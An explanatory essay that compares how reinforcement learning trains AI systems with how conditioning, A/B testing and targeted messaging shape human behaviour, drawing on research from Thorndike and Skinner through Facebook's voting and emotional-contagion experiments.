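# Could the methods that train AI be used to shape people? The argument, the evidence and the risk to human autonomy

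## What it means to optimise a machine, and to optimise a person

Engineers train a modern AI system by repetition. The system produces an output, a program scores it against a target, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that the next output should score a little higher. This cycle often repeats many millions of times. Some researchers and critics of technology argue that the same cycle works on people. They argue that anyone who controls what a person sees and can measure what the person does next could keep adjusting what the person sees until the response matches a target, which could be a belief or a desire as easily as a purchase.

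The claim comes in mild and strong versions. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper on systems that learn by trial and error, warns that such systems could anticipate and shape what users do "without their consent". *Agency engineering*, a forum post, goes much further and predicts that behaviour-predicting technology will "engineer human will from the ground up". Both versions seem plausible because the cycle works so well on machines, so this section starts with machines.

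### How training sets a machine's behaviour

A language model is, mechanically, an enormous formula with adjustable numbers in it. Engineers call the numbers weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe them as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units, which training adjusts when the model makes mistakes. The standard way to adjust them is gradient descent, and the whole method fits on one line:

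$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights together and L for the error. ∇L lists, for each weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. The step size η is a small number, and the minus sign means each weight moves in the direction that reduces the error.

A simple model might use a single weight, w, to predict how many minutes a person will watch a video. It multiplies w by the number of videos on that topic the person has already finished. Someone who has finished two watches the next one for six minutes. If w starts at 1, the prediction is two minutes, the squared error is 16 and the slope of the error with respect to w is −16. With a step size of 0.05, w rises to 1.8 and the error drops to 5.76. Another step takes w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. Because each step reduces the error, w moves toward 3, the correct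 value, without anyone entering it.

This procedure needs a correct answer to compare with, but many tasks have none. No record shows, for example, which video an app should have played. Reinforcement learning instead uses a reward, a number that measures how well an action turned out. (*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the word to research on animal conditioning.) Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical video app. Whenever a user opens the app or skips a clip, the system uses their viewing history to pick the next video. The rule for picking is the policy, and total watch time is the reward. The system tries videos, records how long the person watches, and updates the policy so that picks followed by long viewing become more likely. It must occasionally try a topic the person has never seen,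 to collect data about it.

The one-weight model predicted watch time, whereas the video app's system is meant to increase it. The system needs only the score to do this and can work without a theory of why people watch.

Developers of chat systems use both methods. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text and other content. Post-training then sets how it behaves. The best-known post-training technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two steps. First, crowdworkers pick the better answer from each of many pairs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, on these choices to score any piece of text. Then the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores. For mathematics and code, where a program can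 check the result, that check can supply the reward.

Training gives a machine weights that make high-scoring kinds of output likely. People often describe this as giving the machine goals or intentions, but strictly, "the model wants to be helpful" is shorthand for a disposition to produce such output. The shorthand is useful as long as nobody takes it to mean that the engineers, who worked only on scores, looked inside the model, found an aim and approved it. Gilbert and colleagues point out that a policy can be the best possible one for the reward as written and still miss the purpose behind it. Their example is Twitter, whose users presumably do not go there to maximise their time on the site.

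### The four parts of the loop

An optimisation loop needs a target, a measure of how close the last attempt came, something to adjust, and enough repetitions for small gains to add up. A language app that sends daily reminders has all of these. Suppose it has two reminders, "Time for Spanish" and "Your streak ends tonight" (a streak is an unbroken run of days with practice).

| The loop needs | Training a chat model on human ratings | An app choosing between two reminders |
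|---|---|---|
| A target | Answers that raters prefer | A completed lesson |
| A measurement | The reward model's score | Whether the user finishes a lesson within two hours |
| Something adjustable | The model's weights | How often each text goes out |
| Many repetitions | Round after round of answers and scores | Millions of reminders a day |

The simplest way to run the app's loop is an A/B test. *An Opportunistic Bandit Approach for User Interface Experimentation* (2020) describes the usual procedure: split the users at random into two equal groups, show each group one version of the text, wait for a large enough sample, and keep the winner. Each test is one pass through the loop, and a company that tests the winner against a new version every week is repeating it, with employees carrying out the steps. During an A/B test, half the users keep getting the worse version until the test ends.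 A bandit algorithm, named after slot machines, shifts users toward the better version while the results are still coming in.

Duolingo, the language-learning company, built one. It had been drawing its reminders at random from a pool of pre-written texts. Its engineers took the results of about 200 million reminders over 34 days and scored each text by how many learners completed a lesson after receiving it. Yancey and Settles describe the resulting algorithm in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*. Much of the work was accounting for the ways people differ from slot machines. Learners with long streaks practise whatever text arrives, so a text that only they receive looks better than it is. The engineers therefore compared each text only with others that went to the same type of learner. An ordinary bandit finds the best option and keeps using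 it, but reminders become less effective once a learner has seen them a few times, so the algorithm ranked recently seen texts lower. To decide for how long, the engineers used the forgetting curve with which Duolingo schedules vocabulary. The company reports that within weeks more learners were completing lessons more often. The gains were small. Yancey and Settles report 0.5% more daily active users and a 2% rise in the retention of new users.

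The adjustable part can be a message's timing rather than its wording. At Twitter, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications, and they report in *Is now a good time?* that this led more users to stay with the service.

### Person as environment, person as learner

Duolingo's engineers trained an algorithm on data from learners. In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever a system acts on and gets its rewards from. On this first reading of the claim, the person is the environment, and a machine learns which outputs move people toward a target. The operator must be able to choose what people see and record how they respond, but it does not need to change anybody. The better reminder may have reached people who were already willing to practise and had forgotten. The right evidence for this reading is a randomised comparison between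 messages that the loop has tuned and messages that it has not.

On the other reading, the person is the learner, and the loop adjusts the person's habits, beliefs or wants. Gradient descent has no literal counterpart here, because nobody can compute a slope for every connection in a brain, let alone write in new values. Anyone who wants to train a person has to do it from outside, through the rewards and information the person learns from. Suppose the app's owner wants users to practise before breakfast. The app gives double points for lessons finished before eight, tracks who responds, varies the bonus for each person, and withdraws it after some weeks. This requires control over the consequences of one individual's actions for as long as a habit takes to form. It also requires different evidence of success, which is whether these users still practise in the morning after the bonus ends,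 compared with users who got the same points at random hours. Researchers have built small laboratory versions of this. *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Manipulate You* (proto.life, 2021) describes a game in which an algorithm placed rewards so that players came to favour a target square, then moved the rewards elsewhere while the players kept choosing it.

Much confusion comes from treating evidence for the first reading as proof of the second. Meta's advertising tool is a good example because it was trained with the same loop as chat models. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, started with pairs of past ads that differed only in their text and treated the one with more clicks per view as the preferred answer. They fitted a reward model to those pairs, then trained a language model to write ad text that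 scored highly on it, with penalties for straying too far from the starting model and for writing long text. The reward model was a surrogate model, a stand-in for Facebook's users that let the researchers train the language model without showing anyone an ad.

In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers, those given this model had click-through rates 6.7% higher than those given a model that only imitated good ads (p = 0.0296, fairly close to the usual 0.05 cutoff). They also created 18.5% more text variations, and since Facebook's delivery system favours whichever variation performs best, some of the gain may come from having more texts to choose among. Either way, the model got better at producing what people click, but the trial did not measure whether it changed what Facebook users wanted.

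Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026), in *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing*, give a better idea of how far an increase in one response carries over to others. They work for the company that supplies the system they tested, which assembles app messages from ready-made parts and learns what to send to whom, when, and by which channel. Their randomised trial covered about 8.8 million lapsed users of a delivery app over eleven months, with a tenth of them receiving the app's usual messages as a control group. In the first four months, while marketers kept supplying fresh material, days on which users opened the app from a notification rose by 65.3%, days with any engagement by 2.8%, and days with a conversion, the step the business cares about, by 0.3%, with a margin of 0.24 points either way. Over the next seven months, with no fresh material, the lift in conversions was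 0.2% with a margin of 0.27, which is compatible with no effect. The system therefore had a large effect on taps, the response it targeted most directly, but very little on conversions. Because the messages never stopped, the trial cannot show whether anyone had formed a habit.

One system can fit both readings. Lambert and colleagues observe that the mathematics of reinforcement learning developed around problems with stable rewards, while human preferences drift with experience. If months of recommendations alter a viewer's taste, the video app has changed what it was measuring, and the viewer has learned something even if no engineer made that a target. This is a preference shift, a change in what a person wants caused by the system meant to serve those wants. Even everyday devices might cause one. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that smart thermostats could change what people count as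 a comfortable home. They also raise the harder case of a person who starts watching violent extremist videos, after which the system learns to offer more, and ask who is responsible for what that person now sees.

### Persuasion, manipulation and autonomy

"Steering" is a neutral word for moving a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour toward a target set by someone or something else. Persuasion is steering by reasons and appeals that the person can notice and weigh. Manipulation bypasses or exploits the person's reasoning, usually without their awareness. Autonomy is the capacity to form, examine and act on one's own beliefs and aims.

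These are working definitions, and scholars dispute all of them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds no consensus on what manipulation is and no reliable tools for measuring it, so it does not rule out that systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. On some accounts this is impossible by definition, because a manipulator must intend to manipulate. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* argues for dropping that requirement, so that the algorithm itself can count as the manipulator. Autonomy is just as hard to define. Chatham House's *Mental Autonomy Must be Preserved as Tech Advances* (2020) approaches it through the human right to freedom of thought, which includes a right not to have one's thinking manipulated, so its account also depends on what manipulation means.

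Whether the reminder app manipulates its users depends on which account of manipulation we adopt. Duolingo jokes that most people who swipe its notifications away have probably felt a bit guilty. If a guilt-inducing message gets more lessons finished, a bandit algorithm will send it more often, and nobody at the company has to decide to use guilt. If manipulation requires intent, there is no manipulator here, though on Cardiff's account the algorithm could be one. A learner who installed the app in order to be nagged might consider the message helpful.

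## 1898 to 1997: from conditioning animals and people to training machines

Psychologists trained animals through measurement, reward and repetition decades before engineers trained machines that way, and the engineers took part of their method from the psychologists. For reinforcement learning, at least, the method worked first on animals, then on people under certain conditions, and only later on computers. By the early 1970s psychologists had a fair amount of evidence about the conditions under which it worked on people.

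### Learning from consequences

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes with food in sight outside. Each box opened when the cat did something simple, such as clawing a wire loop or pressing a lever. A new cat would claw, bite and squeeze at everything until it opened the box by accident. Thorndike then put it back and timed it again. In *Animal Intelligence*, which reprints his 1898 study, Thorndike (1911) reports that cat number 12 took 160 seconds to escape the first time, 30 the second and 90 the third, but only six to eight in the last four of its 24 trials. He thought the pleasure of each escape "stamped in" the movement that produced it and the useless movements gradually dropped out, without the cat working out how the box opened.

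Thorndike generalised this into the law of effect. An animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in the same situation if satisfaction closely followed it, and less likely if discomfort did. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change. He defined satisfaction by behaviour, as a state that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or keep. An electric shock at the moment of a wrong step has a strong effect, but a shock ten or twenty seconds later has little or no effect. Thorndike believed that this law and a second one, about repetition, explained all learning, including how infants learn to talk.

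The act that earned the reward could be arbitrary. Thorndike freed some cats only when they licked themselves, and they soon learned to do so immediately after he put them in the box. Over time, the licking shrank to a turn of the head and a flick or two of the tongue. Thorndike did not know why, but a feeble lick usually opened the door, so the cats got no extra reward for a proper one.

B. F. Skinner turned the law of effect into a laboratory science from the 1930s onwards and named the process operant conditioning. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner (1971) defines a reinforcer as a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely to occur again. Food reinforces whatever a hungry animal did just before getting it. Relief can also reinforce behaviour. Someone who escapes a hot sun by stepping into the shade is more likely to do so next time.

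Thorndike had to wait for his cats to hit the loop, but Skinner's technique of shaping by successive approximation removes the wait. To make a pigeon peck a disc, a trainer first feeds it for turning toward the disc, then only for stepping up to it, and finally only for pecking it. This procedure has all four parts of an optimisation loop. The trainer is the measuring instrument, and what the pigeon must do to get food is the part that the trainer adjusts.

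Skinner also found that a trainer need not reward every response. *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), by Charles Ferster and Skinner, compared rules for when to give a reward. A ratio schedule gives a reward after a number of responses, and an interval schedule rewards the first response after a period of time. Either can be fixed or variable. On a variable-ratio schedule, a lever might deliver food once in twenty presses on average, and the animal cannot tell which press will deliver it. Animals on such schedules respond fast and steadily, and they keep responding long after the food stops.

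Psychologists have proposed two compatible explanations for why the animals persist. The first is that the animal can't easily tell when the food has ended. If every press of a lever has produced food, the first press without food is already a change. But if each press has produced food with a probability of one in twenty, the chance that the next twenty presses will all produce nothing is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%, so a long run without food is weak evidence that the food has ended. The second is that the animal has often been rewarded at the end of such runs, which reinforces carrying on through them. Skinner saw the same schedule in state lotteries, which raise money that a government would otherwise have to collect in taxes, without driving anyone to emigrate or vote the government out.

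### Tokens on a hospital ward

Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin tried operant conditioning on long-term psychiatric patients at Anna State Hospital in Illinois, and reported the results in *The Measurement and Reinforcement of Behavior of Psychotics* (1965). Under a system psychologists call a token economy, staff gave patients tokens for jobs on the ward, such as cleaning and serving meals. Patients could spend the tokens on privacy, leave from the ward, time with staff or goods from the hospital shop.

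The clearest of their experiments followed 44 patients through three periods of about twenty days each. Patients earned tokens by working in the first period, received them whether or not they worked in the second, and had to work for them again in the third. Together they did roughly 45 hours of work a day in the first period. That fell almost to nothing in the second and came back in the third. There was no separate control group, but patients received tokens throughout, so work most likely fell because the tokens no longer depended on it.

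This is strong evidence that rewards can change people's behaviour a great deal, but poor evidence that they train people, because training should outlast the reward and here the behaviour disappeared within weeks. The method also depended on staff controlling things that most people outside a hospital can have without asking. In 1972 a federal court in Alabama ruled in *Wyatt v. Stickney* that patients had a right to several of these things, including visits and privacy, so staff could no longer use some of the most effective rewards.

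A later trial gives more reason to think such programmes can have lasting benefits. Gordon Paul and Robert Lentz, in *Psychosocial Treatment of Chronic Mental Patients* (1977), compared three groups of 28 patients over several years. Nearly all the patients in the token programme eventually left hospital and stayed out for at least three months, compared with fewer than half of those in ordinary hospital care. But the programme also taught patients how to look after themselves and deal with other people, so the results cannot be attributed to the tokens alone.

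### Where training failed

Keller and Marian Breland studied under Skinner and then started a business training animals for zoos, fairs and television commercials. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, so they were well placed to show that operant conditioning worked outside the laboratory. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes how it sometimes failed.

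One of their displays called for a raccoon to put coins in a piggy bank. They shaped the behaviour in the usual way, feeding the raccoon first for picking up a coin, then only for dropping it into a metal box, and then only for depositing two. The raccoon was already reluctant to let go of one coin, and when it had two it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in and out of the box. This earned no food, yet it got worse with time, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

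Pigs learned a similar task quickly and did it well for weeks or months. Then one pig after another began dropping the coins on the way to the bank, rooting at them and tossing them in the air, until a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. The Brelands suspected that the pigs were not hungry enough, but making them hungrier made the rooting worse, and a pig could work so slowly that it did not get enough to eat. In another display, about a fifth of the chickens dragged plastic capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor, though they only needed to peck them off a slide.

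Raccoons rub and wash crayfish, pigs root, and chickens break open seed pods. The Brelands used the term instinctive drift for the way a trained response gradually gives way to whatever the species does to get food, even when this delays the food or prevents the animal from getting it. They concluded that conditioning theory rested on three unstated and false assumptions: that an animal starts as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that a trainer can attach any response to any signal about equally well. According to Cattle Dog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Skinner at first took the paper as a desertion, though they later made up.

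Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) compare the drift to Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal that regularly comes before food begins to trigger food-related behaviour. On this reading, the coin had come to signal food, so the pig treated it like food. This would mean that the trainers were also running a second training process, which they had not designed.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found a different sort of failure in children, in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973). They picked 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some a certificate with a gold seal for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later they put the pens out during free play and watched through a one-way mirror. Children who had been promised the certificate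 spent 8.6% of their time drawing, compared with 16.7% for those given nothing and 18.1% for those given the surprise.

The surprise group had received the same certificate, so the certificate itself was not the problem. The researchers' explanation was that children who draw to get a reward come to see drawing as a way to get rewards. The study was small and involved an activity the children already enjoyed, so it did not test what happens when someone pays for a dull task. But the basic finding has held up fairly well. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments in 1999 and found that expected, tangible rewards tended to reduce people's later interest in activities they liked. Anyone who wants to shape what people want, rather than just what they do in the short term, has to consider that people may notice the reward and draw conclusions from it.

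### Skinner's case for designing control, and Chomsky's reply

In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), ten years after the Brelands described their failures, Skinner was still proposing a "technology of behavior" for whole societies. According to EBSCO, the book spent eighteen weeks on the *New York Times* best-seller list.

Skinner starts from the claim that consequences control what people do, whether or not anyone arranged those consequences. A child who no longer needs a parent's reminder to leave for school now depends on clocks. A teacher who only chooses the reading still makes some behaviour more likely and some less. If we decline to control people, Skinner argues, we leave that control to whatever else is acting on them. He counts persuasion as a weak form of control. In his view, believing that a floor will hold is just being likely to walk on it, and we can make someone more likely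 to walk on it by getting them to do so or by assuring them that it will hold. Since control is unavoidable, he concludes, people should design it well.

Skinner warned that people notice punishment and flee or fight back, but seldom resist a reward, even one that harms them later. He gave the example of prisoners who volunteer for risky drug experiments in return for shorter sentences, and asked whether they are really free. He also quoted Rousseau's advice to teachers: "There is no subjugation so perfect as that which keeps the appearance of freedom." Rousseau recommended this because he trusted teachers, but Skinner did not think benevolence was enough of a safeguard.

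To guard against bad controllers, Skinner wanted them to live under their own controls. He also expected people to revolt against controllers who misused their power, according to *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), The Harvard Crimson's review of his book of the same name. This second safeguard is hard to reconcile with his earlier point that well-designed rewards do not provoke revolt.

The linguist Noam Chomsky criticized Skinner's science in *The Case Against B.F. Skinner* (Chomsky, 1971). He distinguished Skinner's laboratory experiments from his claims about human society, and said that Skinner's book offered no evidence for those claims. He accepted that surroundings affect the probability of what people do, but found this uninteresting, since everyone knows that the weather affects who goes to the beach. He looked for more specific predictions and found almost none.

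Chomsky's best argument is that persuasion cannot consist of pointing to pleasant consequences. If it did, a persuasive argument would work just as well with its steps in random order, because it would still point to the same consequences. It would not, because a rational person is moved by an argument when the conclusion follows from the premises, and Skinner's theory has no way to describe "follows from". Chomsky also denies that persuasion is always weak. A doctor who explains convincingly that smoking will kill you may change your behaviour more than any arrangement of rewards.

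In the laboratory, to reinforce a behaviour is to follow it with something that makes it more likely. If Skinner means that, his claim that reinforcement determines everything people do is false. If he means something looser, as when he calls a fascinating hobby "reinforcing", he is only saying that people enjoy their hobbies, and the laboratory results no longer apply. Chomsky adds that a society could follow Skinner's principles by reserving good jobs for people who say approved things. Everyone else would go without those jobs, though nobody would have punished them for speaking.

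Chomsky seriously weakened the claim that reinforcement explains all human behaviour. The narrower claim, that whoever controls someone's rewards can change what that person does, mostly survives his criticism, and the results with patients at Anna State Hospital supported it for ward work. An optimisation loop also doesn't need the complete science of behaviour that Chomsky found missing. Duolingo's engineers could find out which reminder led people to finish more lessons without knowing why it did.

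### From the laboratory to the computer

Alan Turing, the British mathematician, had proposed training machines by reward in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He suggested writing a simple program, a "child machine", and educating it, instead of writing one with an adult's abilities. Events that led to a reward signal would become more likely to recur, and events that led to a punishment signal would become less likely. This is the law of effect applied to a machine. Turing tried the method but admitted he had taught his machine only a few things. He also saw that a pupil that learns only from rewards and punishments can receive no more information than they carry, a limit that resembles Chomsky's point about arguments. He therefore wanted a second channel for giving the machine instructions in words.

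Lambert and colleagues recount that engineers adopted the psychologists' word "reinforcement" in the 1960s, although much of the early work under that name used supervised learning. Harry Klopf brought back trial-and-error learning in 1972. The field also took mathematics from control theory, the engineering study of how best to steer a physical system, particularly the equations Richard Bellman published in 1957 for adding up future rewards.

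Meanwhile, psychologists had found that a reward following a signal is not enough for an animal to learn about the signal. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin trained rats to expect a shock after a noise. He then sounded the noise together with a light and gave the same shock. The rats could already predict the shock from the noise, so they learned very little about the light, an effect Kamin called blocking.

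Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into a formula in 1972: animals learn in proportion to how wrong their prediction was. For a single signal, the rule is

$$V \leftarrow V + a(r - V)$$

V is the reward the animal expects after the signal, r is the reward it gets, and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose a bell comes before a drop of juice (r = 1) and a = 0.2. The animal expects nothing at first. After three trials with juice, the experimenter rings the bell but gives no juice.

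| Trial | Expected (V) | Received (r) | Prediction error | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.488 | 0 | −0.488 | 0.390 |

The drops are all the same size, but the animal learns less from each one than from the one before, because it expected more. Once V reaches 1, further juice doesn't change it. When several signals appear together, Rescorla and Wagner add up the signals' predictions before working out the error. This explains blocking. The noise already predicts the whole shock, so the error is zero and the animal learns nothing about the light.

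Language models learn by a version of the same arithmetic. The slope of half the squared prediction error with respect to V is −(r − V), so one step of gradient descent on that quantity, with step size a, gives exactly the rule above. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had published an equivalent rule for electronic circuits in 1960, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out the connection in 1981.

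The rule contradicts one of Skinner's main findings, however. If a lever delivers food once in twenty presses, V settles around 0.05. When the food stops, V shrinks by the same fraction per press as it would from 1, so it should reach any given low level sooner. If behaviour simply followed V, habits built on occasional rewards would fade first, but in Skinner's animals they lasted longest. A formula can therefore fit many experiments on learning and still miss the effect that someone trying to control behaviour would most like to use.

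Sutton and Barto's next step was to deal with rewards that arrive late. A chess player gets a result only at the end of the game, after dozens of moves that might have caused it. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton set out in full in 1988, lets the player learn before the result comes in, by comparing each prediction with the next one. Brian Christian, a writer on machine learning, explains it with a weather forecast in *#92* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), a podcast interview. If on Monday you put the chance of rain on Friday at 80%, and on Tuesday at 60%, you can already correct whatever led you to say 80%, since Tuesday's guess is probably the better one. In symbols:

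$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + a\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This rule differs from the earlier one only in using the next prediction in place of the rewards that have not yet arrived.

If a light comes on before the bell, the expectation of juice gradually extends back to the light. With a = 0.2 and γ = 1, the bell's value goes 0.20, 0.36, 0.488 as before. The light's value stays at 0 on the first trial, because the bell does not yet predict anything, then rises to 0.04 on the second and 0.104 on the third. With enough trials, the light predicts the juice as well as the bell does, although juice never directly follows it. Gerald Tesauro used this method in the 1990s to train a backgammon program, and Lambert and colleagues note that Q-learning, the basis of many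 modern reinforcement learning systems, uses the same kind of update to score actions.

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, took the idea back to biology. It compared the error term in temporal-difference learning with Schultz's recordings from monkey brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. When juice came unexpectedly, the cells fired in a burst. Once a monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. The error term follows the same pattern. It is positive at an unexpected reward or a signal that predicts one, zero when an expected reward arrives, and negative when an expected reward is missing.

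The resemblance between the recordings and the formula does not prove that dopamine cells cause learning, but later experiments made this much more likely. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) repeated the blocking procedure with rats and used light to switch on their dopamine cells when the expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the signal they would otherwise have ignored.

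The comparison between how reward trains brains and how it trains machines is more than a metaphor, because at least one kind of learning in animals follows a rule close to the one engineers use. There is every reason to expect something similar in people. This could be of some practical use to a person who wants to control others, since a surprising reward should teach more than an expected one, and a signal that reliably comes before a reward should take on some of its appeal.

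This is still far from control over what a person believes or wants. The rule describes how expectations change given the rewards, and it applies equally to someone learning from a casino and someone learning from the weather. It gives the casino no power beyond the control it already had over the payouts. An engineer can type in the value of r for a computer but not for a person, because what counts as a reward for a person depends on hunger, upbringing and, as the drawing experiment suggests, what the person makes of being offered one. The monkeys were learning when to expect juice, and the activity of their dopamine cells doesn't explain how a doctor's argument gets a smoker to quit.

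A controller would also need to know which learning rule the person follows. In simulations by Dan and Loewenstein (*From choice architecture to choice engineering*, 2019), learners chose the target 64% of the time when the reward schedule was designed for the right model of how they learn, and 53% when it was designed for the wrong one. Chance alone would give 50%.

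## 2012 to 2023: experiments on internet users and the argument drawn from them

A company with enough users can run A/B tests on millions of people at once, so it does not have to know how any one of them learns. In the early 2010s, researchers at Facebook and several American universities ran such experiments on voting and mood. The effects were tiny, but in 2018 the AI researcher François Chollet cited Facebook's experiments as evidence that a platform could control what its users feel and decide.

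### Votes and moods on Facebook

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, almost every adult American who opened Facebook saw a message at the top of the page encouraging them to vote. The message was part of an experiment that Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) describe in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. It included a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button and a count of the users who had clicked the button. About 60 million people saw a version that also showed the faces of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the message without faces, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records, so they did not have to rely on users' own reports of whether they had voted.

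Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with their friends' faces than among those who saw no message. The version without faces had no measurable effect. A person's likelihood of voting was also 0.224 percentage points higher for each close friend who had received the version with faces. The researchers estimated that the message produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

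Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, when voters were hearing far more from the campaigns. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports turnout of 74.08% among users assigned to the messages and 73.91% among users assigned to none, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010, the estimate rose to 0.24 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). The true effect might still be close to zero, but the estimate was in the same direction as in the first experiment.

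*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment on mood, which covered 689,003 people for one week in January 2012. For some people, Facebook's feed left out 10% to 90% of friends' posts that contained positive words, depending on the person. For others, it left out posts with negative words in the same range of proportions. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. A program counted the emotional words in participants' own posts.

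When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in what they wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so a drop of 0.1 points means one fewer positive word for every five people. Hiding positive posts also made people write about 3% less overall, a proportionally larger change than the drop in positive words.

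The study counted words and did not ask anyone how they felt. Someone whose friends sound gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact, without feeling any gloomier. The effect on mood could therefore be smaller than the effect on words, or it could be larger if people hide their feelings online.

Facebook had not asked the participants whether they wanted to take part, and the researchers treated acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent. Verma (2014), who was editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. He added that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules that protect research subjects.

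### Ads for introverts and extraverts

Facebook's own experiments gave everyone in a group the same treatment. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether advertisers could do better by giving people different messages depending on their personality. Facebook did not let advertisers choose an audience by personality, but they could choose people who had "liked" particular pages. The researchers had a database of personality questionnaires and Likes from millions of users. In it, for example, people who liked the science fiction series "Stargate" tended to be introverted, while people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

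In the largest of their three studies, they advertised a British beauty retailer to women, with ads written for either extraverts or introverts. The campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. Of the women who saw an ad that suited their personality, 0.0151% bought something, compared with 0.0098% of those who saw the other kind. They were therefore 1.54 times as likely to buy, but this amounted to only about one extra purchase for every 19,000 women a suitable ad reached. Suitable ads did not get more clicks.

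In the other two studies, the researchers advertised games. People were 1.31 times as likely to install a crossword app after an ad that suited their openness to new experience, though nearly all of this increase came from people who scored low on openness. For a puzzle game with a mostly introverted audience, the researchers replaced "Intense action and brain-bending puzzles!" with an offer to wind down after a hard day. The share of people who installed the game rose from 0.32% to 0.37%.

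A serious weakness of these comparisons is that nobody assigned users to ads at random. Facebook's delivery system shows ads to people it predicts will respond, so the women who saw one ad may have differed from those who saw another in ways unrelated to the match. The researchers replied that such differences were unlikely to produce the same pattern in several studies. They also inferred each person's personality from a single Like, and a platform that used someone's whole history might guess it much better.

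Newer research supports the basic idea. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT wrote to suit people's psychological profiles were more influential than untailored messages, in studies with a total of 1,788 participants. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that political ads suited to the viewer's personality kept their advantage even when shown with pop-up warnings.

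In all of these studies, the researchers chose the messages in advance, tried them for a day or a couple of weeks, and stopped, so none of the studies ran an optimisation loop on anyone. The researchers tested which messages get a response, treating the person as the environment, and did not check whether anyone's beliefs or tastes had changed a month later.

### How a tiny effect adds up

An effect of 0.39 percentage points means about one extra voter for every 256 people who see the message. If it held for all 60 million people who saw their friends' faces, it would produce about 234,000 votes. The estimate of 60,000 is much lower because the researchers counted only the kind of user they could match to a voting record, and assumed no effect on the rest. They had records from states with about 40% of the country's registered voters, so they scaled up accordingly. Jones and colleagues set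 out the formula, and with roughly 6.2 million matched users who saw the faces in 2010 it gives

$$\frac{0.0039 \times 6{,}200{,}000}{0.40} \approx 60{,}000$$

The margin of error is wide. At the usual 95% level, anything from about 9,000 to 110,000 direct votes would fit the data.

Whether such numbers could change an election depends on which candidate the extra voters favour. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Suppose a platform shows the message to two million people in a state like that and 7,800 more people vote as a result. If they split evenly, the outcome stays the same. If 55% favour one candidate, that candidate gains a net 780 votes, more than Bush's margin. Facebook showed its message to nearly everyone, but a company that wanted to help one side could show it only to that side's supporters, and that side would then gain all 7,800 votes.

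However, the same effect is close to zero for any single user. If the message put nobody off voting, it led one person in 256 to vote and made no difference to the rest. A platform can therefore have real power over an election result with almost no power over any particular voter.

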